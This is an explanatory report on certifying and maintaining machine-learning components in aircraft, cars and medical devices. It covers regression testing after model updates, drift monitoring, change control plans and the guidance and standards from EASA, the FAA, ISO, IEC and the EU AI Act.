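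A team can't reliably predict which cases will newly fail without running them. Yan and colleagues found that newly failing images tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but so did many other images. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no signal works universally to predict which samples will regress after an update. A new model may also still classify an image correctly but lose the old model's resistance to small disturbances, according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024).

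### Which evidence expires?

Configuration control means that every artifact has an identified version and every change is approved and recorded. For the interlock, it covers requirements, code, tests and tools. For the detector, it must also cover images, labels, annotation instructions, data splits, the whole learning engine, weights, preprocessing, decision thresholds, the converted inference model and any monitors.

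Lineage records identify the data and settings behind each model. After a change, the team also needs to know which versions each test result depends on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns robots that revise their own learning procedures, recommends recording the component versions used in every check and marking the check as stale when any of them changes. Applied to the pedestrian detector, the rule might work like this:

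| Change | Still usable | To redo |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected label in the test set | Weights | Scores of the old and new versions |
| Lower threshold for reacting | Weights, datasets | Error rates, tests of the whole car |
| New training images or a new loss function | Requirements, untouched test set | Training, conversion, every test of the model, tests of the whole car |
| New processor in the car | Trained model and its results | Conversion, comparison with the trained model, timing, tests on the new processor |
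| Snow added to the operational design domain | Older images, after review | Hazard analysis, requirements, data requirements, training, all tests |

Traces still limit what must be redone where artifacts are separate. An engineer can use them to find the data requirements that mention snow and leave the others alone. But every test of the detector's outputs depends on the same weights, so retraining makes all those results out of date. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's approach, any change to the platform that runs the model or to the development environment also requires an impact analysis, and that earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over.

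Retesting a model on all stored images takes little effort, because a computer can process 30,000 of them overnight. The expensive parts of a full retest are new labels, driving tests and human review. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted retesting for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the system when core behaviour or exposure to hazards changes. Targeted retesting is sensible after replacing a cable, but a team can't call a retraining minor until it has compared the outputs of the old and new models.

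### Accepting or rejecting an update

A regression test set is a fixed collection of cases that the team runs on every version. It should include past failures, cases from the hazard analysis and a broad sample of ordinary ones. The team also needs an acceptance rule, written before it sees the results. For the pedestrian detector, the rule might be (the numbers are invented):

- The new version meets every original requirement, in each condition, on test images that played no part in its development.
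- It has no new failures among 300 critical cases, such as children running out between parked cars.
- It has at most 50 new failures among 10,000 other cases, and in no condition do they outnumber the repairs.

The update from 95 to 96 per cent would fail this rule because it broke 150 cases. The rule should also say which total its percentages are based on. Schumann and colleagues divide new failures by all cases, which gives 1.50 per cent here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 1.58 per cent.

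*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that limited new failures to zero or a small constant. A limit of zero is reasonable for a short list of critical cases, but on a large set it would block nearly every update. Even when Yan and colleagues averaged 16 models in each version, 1.7 per cent of the images newly failed. By the rule of three, even if none of 300 independent critical cases newly fails, the true rate of new failures in such cases could be as high as 1 per cent.

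The regression set must stay out of the training data. When a car fails to detect a cyclist at dusk, the team should collect several similar scenes from different places, train on some and keep the others for regression tests. The safety case has to change with the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes claims that compare each version with the one before, supported by dated evidence that engineers can trace to earlier versions. Each version must still meet the original limits, because a long series of updates, each slightly worse than the last, could end far below them.

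### Learned or still learning?

All this assumes that the model stays fixed between releases. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which doesn't change after deployment, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will focus on learned AI, and that EASA is also starting with models trained offline.

The main reason for this order is that test results apply only to the weights that were tested. If 1,000 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there would soon be 1,000 different models, and running 30,000 tests on each would take 30 million tests. The aircraft also have no annotators on board, so a runway detector that learned from its own outputs could treat its mistakes as correct examples. After an accident, investigators would need the exact weights in use at the time, and the only copy might be in the wreckage.

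Continual learning might make a model safer by letting it adapt to a scratched lens or an unfamiliar airport. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that field data may improve performance while weakening constraints that developers have already validated. An operator can get much of the benefit by collecting data in service, training on the ground and releasing a tested version to the whole fleet, although the old model keeps its weakness until that release.

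### When the world changes

A model can get worse without any change to its weights, for example when electric scooters appear on the streets, cameras age, or a city introduces new road signs. Engineers call such changes drift. Heyn and colleagues call a model "stale" once changes in its context have reduced its performance below an acceptable level. Runtime monitors can indicate that retraining is due, but developers have to specify the monitors during design, before they know what will change.

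The monitors that are easiest to run track the inputs. Suppose the anomaly detector rejected 2 per cent of images during testing and now rejects 4 per cent. Something has changed, perhaps people's winter clothing, but we can't tell from the rejection rate whether the pedestrian detector is making more mistakes. The rate can also stay at 2 per cent while the pedestrian detector's performance falls, if the anomaly detector doesn't classify the new scenes as unusual.

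To measure misses, someone has to label images from the road, including images in which the detector reported nothing. Suppose the accepted miss rate is 2 per cent and annotators check 500 pedestrians a month, each from a different journey. They should find about ten misses a month, and the team investigates if there are 20 or more. If the miss rate is still 2 per cent, this threshold produces a false alarm in about 0.3 per cent of months. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, the team has about an 87 per cent chance of detecting the increase in any given month. The same check would be of little use for a miss rate of one in 10,000, so the team would have to rely on incident reports and on disagreements between sensors.

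Field data can also reveal a missing requirement. If a car brakes for a person pictured on a bus advertisement, the team can write a requirement about pictures of people and collect images for it. The team then retrains the model and runs the regression set, which should now include people standing beside buses, because training on the new images might cause the detector to miss real people there. Monitors can help collect new images, but Heyn and colleagues point out that it is hard to specify which images to collect without a measure of variety.

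Regulators of medical devices face the same problem. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on monitoring AI devices in use. The agency noted that tests on past cases aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing surroundings, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. Industry groups replied that existing quality rules, such as those on feedback and complaints, are enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Complaints are a weak substitute for measurement here, because a doctor who doesn't know that the software missed a disease won't report the error.

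### Changes authorised in advance

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes normally need a new submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make them without a new submission.

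The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, how often updates will come, and whether they will be automatic and the same on every device.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and release updates, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
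- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The plan must link each change to a specific evaluation in the protocol, which restores the trace from a change to its tests. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients within the approved population.

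The FDA wants a device maker's change plan to include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, and all must stay within the device's intended use. It will consider automatic updates and suggests that makers set boundaries for them. If a maker releases a version that misses an acceptance criterion, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

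The developers of Fibresolve, which the FDA authorised in 2024, have already used its plan. The software analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1 instead. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), the developers, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients.

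| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions agreed on 96.7 per cent of patients, so ten results changed. Since version 2 was right about six more patients overall, it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. These changes are too few to establish an improvement, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues don't treat the difference as statistically significant.

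The plan's acceptance rule required evidence that neither rate had fallen by more than 10 percentage points and that the software still met the original minimum performance. This margin is generous for software that finds 41 per cent of cases. It also limits only the net change, so a version that missed nearly a quarter of the patients found by version 1 (eight of 34) but found eight others would still have met the margin for sensitivity. Comparing each update with the originally authorised version is a better feature of the rule, because it stops small losses from accumulating over several updates. The 300 patients had already been used to test version 1, and each further reuse would weaken the evidence.

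The FDA's current guidance, issued under the same title in August 2025, keeps the three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

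Few makers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised in the US from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4 per cent. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and couldn't identify the barriers. One barrier may be that the maker must know, before the product is in use, which changes it will need and how to test them. A plan can cover retraining on more scans of the same kind, but not a failure that nobody anticipated.

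## What do regulators and standards ask developers to produce?

By December 2026, neither Europe nor the United States had a complete set of binding rules in force for learned functions in aircraft, cars or medical devices. Developers work from older laws written for conventional products, guidance that regulators can still revise, and voluntary standards. Aviation has the most detailed guidance, so its documents show most clearly what a developer may have to hand over.

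### The W-shaped process

EASA's March 2024 guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2, has no legal force of its own, but EASA can refer to it when setting conditions for a particular certification project. Its central idea is learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a definition of this as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise, and be robust.

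This assurance applies to the machine-learning constituent, which SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) defines as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity. For Daedalean's landing aid, the constituent would include both networks and the code that prepares the camera images for them. That code is included because a wrongly scaled image can spoil the output as badly as wrong weights can.

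EASA arranges the work in the shape of a W. For a runway detector, the steps go like this:

1. Engineers allocate system requirements to the constituent and define its design domain, for example the range of image brightness it must handle.
2. They write data requirements, then collect, label and prepare the images and split them into three sets.
3. They choose the model type, the loss function and the performance targets.
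4. They train models and compare them on the validation set.
5. They test the chosen model on the test set.
6. They convert it into the inference model and implement it on the aircraft's computer.
7. They verify the inference model there and integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. They check the data and the learning process independently, then verify the requirements on the constituent and the whole system.

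The first five steps form one V and the last three form another. At the peak between them, the team has fully verified the model on the training computer, but this is not the version that will fly. The conventional V-model has no such point. Components without machine learning follow their own V in parallel.

The W also has arrows pointing back to earlier steps. If the model does badly in step 5, the team may have to correct the data or the training settings, and EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set. At Daedalean's speed of about 20 seconds an image, labelling a replacement set of 30,000 images would take about 170 hours, not counting the flights needed to film them.

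### Objectives for data and models

EASA numbers its objectives and suggests ways to meet each one. The table lists some of the main objectives, with invented examples for the runway detector.

| Objective | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the constituent's design domain and trace it to the system's operational domain | Brightness limits trace to "daylight" |
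| DA-04 | Write requirements for data quality, including origin, labelling and independence | No test airport appears in training |
| DA-08 | Pass derived requirements to the safety assessment | "Images are 640 pixels wide" |
| DM-07 | Verify the data throughout preparation | Check the outlines again after cropping |
| LM-04 | Give quantified generalisation bounds | The miss rate on new images is at most 2 points above the measured rate |
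| LM-09 | Measure the trained model on the test set and report to the safety assessment | The hazard analysis uses the measured miss rate |
| LM-10 | Test the model against its requirements and check that tests cover them all | Each limit on glare has test images |

DA-08 carries over the DO-178C rule for requirements that have no parent requirement. Under this rule, decisions such as shrinking the images go to the people who assess the aircraft's safety.

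EASA also wants each dataset to be traceable to its source and every operation on the data to be reproducible. None of the objectives in the table requires developers to trace a weight to a requirement; the traces stop at artifacts that people can read.

The constituent's domain may be narrower than the system's, provided that the system copes with the difference. For example, a detector might work only in visibility above 4 kilometres on an aircraft that also flies in lower visibility. In exceptional cases, one of the constituent's ranges may be wider than the system's, because examples from just outside the operating limits can improve the model's performance inside them.

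To assess representativeness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests on simple quantities such as altitude and time of day. It accepts that these tests are too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. One alternative is a program that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended domain. It must give a high probability for datasets from the domain and a low one for others, which developers can test without labels. Developers should choose the method and its requirements first, so that they don't pick a method because their existing data passes it.

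How independent the test set must be depends on how critical the function is. For low-criticality uses, EASA would consider allowing some overlap between the test and training data. That concession is hard to defend when the test score is the main evidence. If a detector misses 5 per cent of new runways, and a tenth of the test images are training images that it has memorized, the measured miss rate falls to 4.5 per cent.

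EASA admits that what LM-04 calls for is often impractical for large networks. As an alternative, its paper points to bounds calculated from a large separate test set, for which developers would need more test images rather than more theory.

EASA does not accept models that learn in operation, and it limits unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels, to the lowest assurance levels. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned items at levels A or B. It also asks for documents that conventional software never needed, such as an assessment of whether users will lose skills by relying on the system.

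### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work together with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

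EASA's proposal sets out a general framework, which a second proposal is meant to apply to particular fields of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. Comments on the first closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them.

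The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, argues that labelling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. If "understanding" means following a network's calculations, this standard would exclude most image-processing networks. EASA asks only that users, organisations and authorities get explanations that suit the safety and operational context. The runway outline on Daedalean's display might be enough explanation for a pilot.

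In the proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, from June 2026, EASA adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent. Issue 3 is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap.

### A standard that keeps slipping

EASA's objectives and proposed rules do not fully explain how to do the work. DO-178C provides that guidance for conventional software, and ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983, is meant to provide it for machine learning.

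The standard's first issue covers aircraft and air traffic control functions up to level C, and only those that use supervised learning completed before release. Developers must still do the usual hazard assessment, and if it puts the function at level A or B, they can't use the standard. The standard also excludes information security and human factors.

A first ballot on ED-324 ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from 1 August. At that time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) also described it as a draft that month. EUROCAE expects the accompanying use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

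EASA was already concerned in 2025 that the standard, now delayed, might come too late to support its rules. Until it is published, the maker of a level C runway-sign reader has to agree with the authority on its evidence case by case.

### Process or product?

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications, such as Collins's Recommended Cruise Level, before writing general rules. It is concerned that ED-324 gives too little weight to the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for each system. The definitions below are from Bezzecchi and colleagues. The examples are invented and describe a network that estimates the distance to a runway.

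| Characteristic | What it measures | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Within 10 metres on 99% of labelled images |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the design domain | No distance when no runway is in view |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Average error below 5 metres on new runways |
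| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, statistically | 95% confidence in the limit on average error |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | At most 1 metre for a 5% change in brightness |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values | Images from every permitted approach angle |

Separating precision from expected error is useful. For example, Daedalean's network looked precise on images from its training flights, but its median error was about ten times as large on new runways.

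The FAA's definition of intended behaviour is weaker, because it depends only on whether the input lies inside the design domain. Daedalean's system mistook a river with two bridges for a runway while flying between airports. It was outside its domain, so the mistake counts as unintended behaviour. The same mistake beside a runway, during an approach, would count as intended behaviour with a large error. An average over thousands of images could easily hide that error, although it is the kind of fault that assessors want to find.

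At a meeting with the FAA in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE described the draft of ED-324 as performance-based, with requirements set for the whole system and effort proportionate to the harm a failure could do. They consider a deployed model to be software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Whether a learned function counts as correct still depends on the error limit someone sets.

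In practice, the FAA and EASA ask for much of the same evidence. The FAA's list includes data completeness, which concerns development, and EASA's process includes tests of the inference model on the aircraft's computer. They differ mainly over how to treat a model with excellent test results but poor training records. The FAA's approach gives more weight to the test results.

Under a third approach, the Overarching Properties, an applicant may use evidence about the process, the product or both, as long as it supports the claims of intent, correctness and innocuity. Paul and colleagues report that the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as a basis for an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards don't suit. The report that introduced them is not official guidance, as Tan points out, so an applicant can't simply choose this route today.

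The runway-alignment study also gives little indication of whether an applicant could find enough evidence at level A. Paul and colleagues chose their example from four candidates using a weighted score. They gave model complexity and suitability for publication a weight of 9 each, and the maturity of the verification evidence a weight of 0. That was sensible for research into how to structure an argument, but someone still has to show that the evidence can support the argument.

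### Road vehicles

Car makers rely more on standards and less on regulators' guidance. In the United States they certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard requires them to follow ISO 26262. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. In both places, ISO 26262 is the usual reference for software whose malfunction could cause harm.

For *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software part of ISO 26262 clause by clause. They counted 83 methods, such as code inspections and ways of deriving tests, and assessed which would still apply to a learned component. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASIL grades.

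| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector built on a deep network has both problems, so its developers can use at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods, by weight.

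Salay and Czarnecki adapted ISO 26262 to such components by rewriting the clauses that didn't fit and adding new ones. The first addition was a decision gate, under which a team must write ordinary code whenever it can specify a safety requirement completely. The gate allows machine learning for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody can fully define a pedestrian, but not for "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", which conventional processing of radar or lidar signals can do. If the car only has to avoid whatever is in front of it, the team should use the obstacle requirement and leave machine learning out. Applied to aviation, the gate would also rule out networks that imitate a known table.

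ISO 26262 requires a specification detailed enough to implement each software unit. For learned units, Salay and Czarnecki replaced this with the strongest partial specification the team can write and a requirements specification for the datasets. Reviewers must then check that the two together cover the input domain adequately.

A partial specification can contain sufficient conditions, which identify some things that are certainly pedestrians, and necessary conditions, which rule other things out. An upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this condition isn't necessary, because a wheelchair user may not meet it. Being less than 8 feet tall is necessary for practical purposes, so a detector that reports a 10-foot pedestrian has made a mistake. The height rule is easy to check if the car can measure the distance, but the body-part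 rule is hard to check because a program can't recognise a leg from a written definition any better than it can recognise a pedestrian.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that hasn't malfunctioned but doesn't perform well enough, which ISO 26262 largely leaves out. For example, a network might run exactly as programmed and still miss a pedestrian. However, ISO 21448 doesn't set out in detail how to develop a learned component.

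ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses that gap. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. It builds on both earlier standards and covers safety requirements for the AI component, choice of model, verification, confidence in the training tools, monitoring in use and an argument that the component is safe enough. It also gives datasets their own life cycle, in which developers analyse a dataset's safety risks, write its requirements, design and build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it.

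This covers the second half of Salay and Czarnecki's proposal in much more detail. It doesn't specify how many images are enough or what miss rate is acceptable, so developers still have to derive those figures for each car. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, but it is unlikely to appear before 2027. Until then, car makers have to combine ISO/PAS 8800 with the 2018 edition, whose software clauses assume that people write the code.

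### Medical devices

The basic standard for medical software, IEC 62304, also dates from before deep learning became widespread. It sorts software into class A if a failure can't injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. Developers must write requirements for all three classes and an architecture for classes B and C. For class C, they must also document the design of each unit in enough detail for somebody to implement it correctly.

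That last demand creates the same difficulty as low-level requirements do in aviation. The demand for traceability is easier to meet, because IEC 62304 requires links between system requirements, software requirements, system tests and risk control measures, but not from every line of code. A developer can trace "find at least 90 per cent of tumours" to a test on patients' scans without explaining any of the model's weights.

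Medical device manufacturers can now use IEC PAS 63621, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, published in March 2026, to manage their data. It requires them to plan, acquire, develop, supply and retire the data under a documented process. They must choose the data characteristics that matter for the intended use and patients, set acceptance criteria and give reasons for both. They must also use their risk management process to decide whether the data could contribute to harm.

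When a dataset fails its checks, the manufacturer has to find out why. Suppose a set of lung scans should include at least 200 from each of three makes of scanner, but has only 40 from one of them. If few hospitals own that make, the manufacturer needs to collect more scans. But a cleaning program may have rejected the files, in which case the manufacturer needs to correct the program, and the fault may have damaged other datasets too. IEC also requires the analysis to consider whether a requirement is missing.

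IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for bought or inherited software with inadequate development records. The new specification defines "data of unknown provenance" in almost the same way. An old hospital archive could easily count as such data if nobody recorded who made the diagnoses. The specification is voluntary, and documents of its type lapse after four years unless IEC replaces them.

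Manufacturers already follow ISO 14971 when they assess a device's risks. A companion document on machine learning was in final draft in 2025, and ISO's *Medical devices* (2025) gives 20 November as the vote's closing date.

In the United States, the FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence before most higher-risk medical devices go on sale. Its draft guidance of January 2025 lists what an application for an AI-enabled device should contain. For the data, this includes how the manufacturer collected and cleaned them, how well they represent the intended patients, who established the correct answers and how, and how the manufacturer kept test data separate. For the model, it includes the architecture, inputs and outputs, loss function, training settings and decision thresholds. The application should also include test results for relevant groups of patients and, where appropriate, a plan for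 monitoring the device in use.

According to Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, the draft proposes giving device users some of this information through labelling that covers known limitations and failure modes, performance in subgroups where clinically relevant, and how the manufacturer updates the model. A manufacturer that plans to retrain the model after approval can add a predetermined change control plan.

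The FDA's recommendations centre on results in patients, so they are closer to the FAA's idea of product evidence than to EASA's list of development objectives. But the FDA also asks for a good deal of information about training. A reviewer who knows that all the training scans came from one hospital has a reason to ask for results from other hospitals.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. These requirements apply directly to medical devices, but to aircraft and cars only through other laws.

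A medical device counts as high-risk if AI is a safety component of the device, or is the device itself, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic software in Europe needs such an assessment. Three of the resulting duties concern the artifacts:

- Data: the manufacturer must document where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them, and must look for gaps and harmful bias. The training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
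- Documentation: before sale, the manufacturer must describe the design choices, training methods, data and tests, with dated and signed test reports. It keeps this file for ten years and can combine it with the file that medical-device law already requires.
- Records: the device must log events automatically throughout its life, and the manufacturer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

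The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices to the indirect route used for aircraft and cars. Manufacturers should check the amended law before setting a schedule, but they have little to gain from delaying the records, because nobody can reconstruct years later who labelled a scan and with what instructions.

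For aircraft and cars, the Act instead requires the Commission to take the same requirements into account when it writes new rules under aviation and vehicle law. Article 108 does this for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. The duties therefore begin in each sector when that sector's own rules start to apply.

### Artifacts by sector

The table combines binding duties with guidance and voluntary standards. The last row shows how firm the demands were in December 2026.

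| Artifact | Aviation | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements on the machine-learning constituent; derived requirements sent to the safety assessment | Safety requirements on the AI component, derived from those on the vehicle | Software requirements traced to system tests and risk controls |
| Limits of use | Design domain with measurable ranges | Operational design domain | Intended use and patient population |
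| Data | Quality requirements, traces to the source, verification results | Dataset requirements, design, safety analysis, verification and maintenance | Requirements with acceptance criteria; records of origin and labelling |
| Training | Learning requirements, training curves, reliance on tools | Choice of model, development measures, confidence in tools | Model description, loss function, training settings |
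| Tests | Results for the trained model and the inference model | Results for the component and the vehicle | Results on independent patient data, including subgroups |
| Argument for approval | Compliance with objectives, or a method agreed with the authority | Safety case, including an argument for the AI component | Risk management file and application or technical documentation |
| After release | Recorded data and performance monitoring | Monitoring in the field and dataset maintenance | Monitoring, complaints, logs and any change control plan |
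| Status | EASA guidance in use, rules proposed; ED-324 in draft at the last listing in October | ISO/PAS 8800 published but voluntary; new ISO 26262 in preparation | IEC 62304 and IEC PAS 63621 published; FDA recommendations issued as a draft in 2025; AI Act duties due in 2027 or later |
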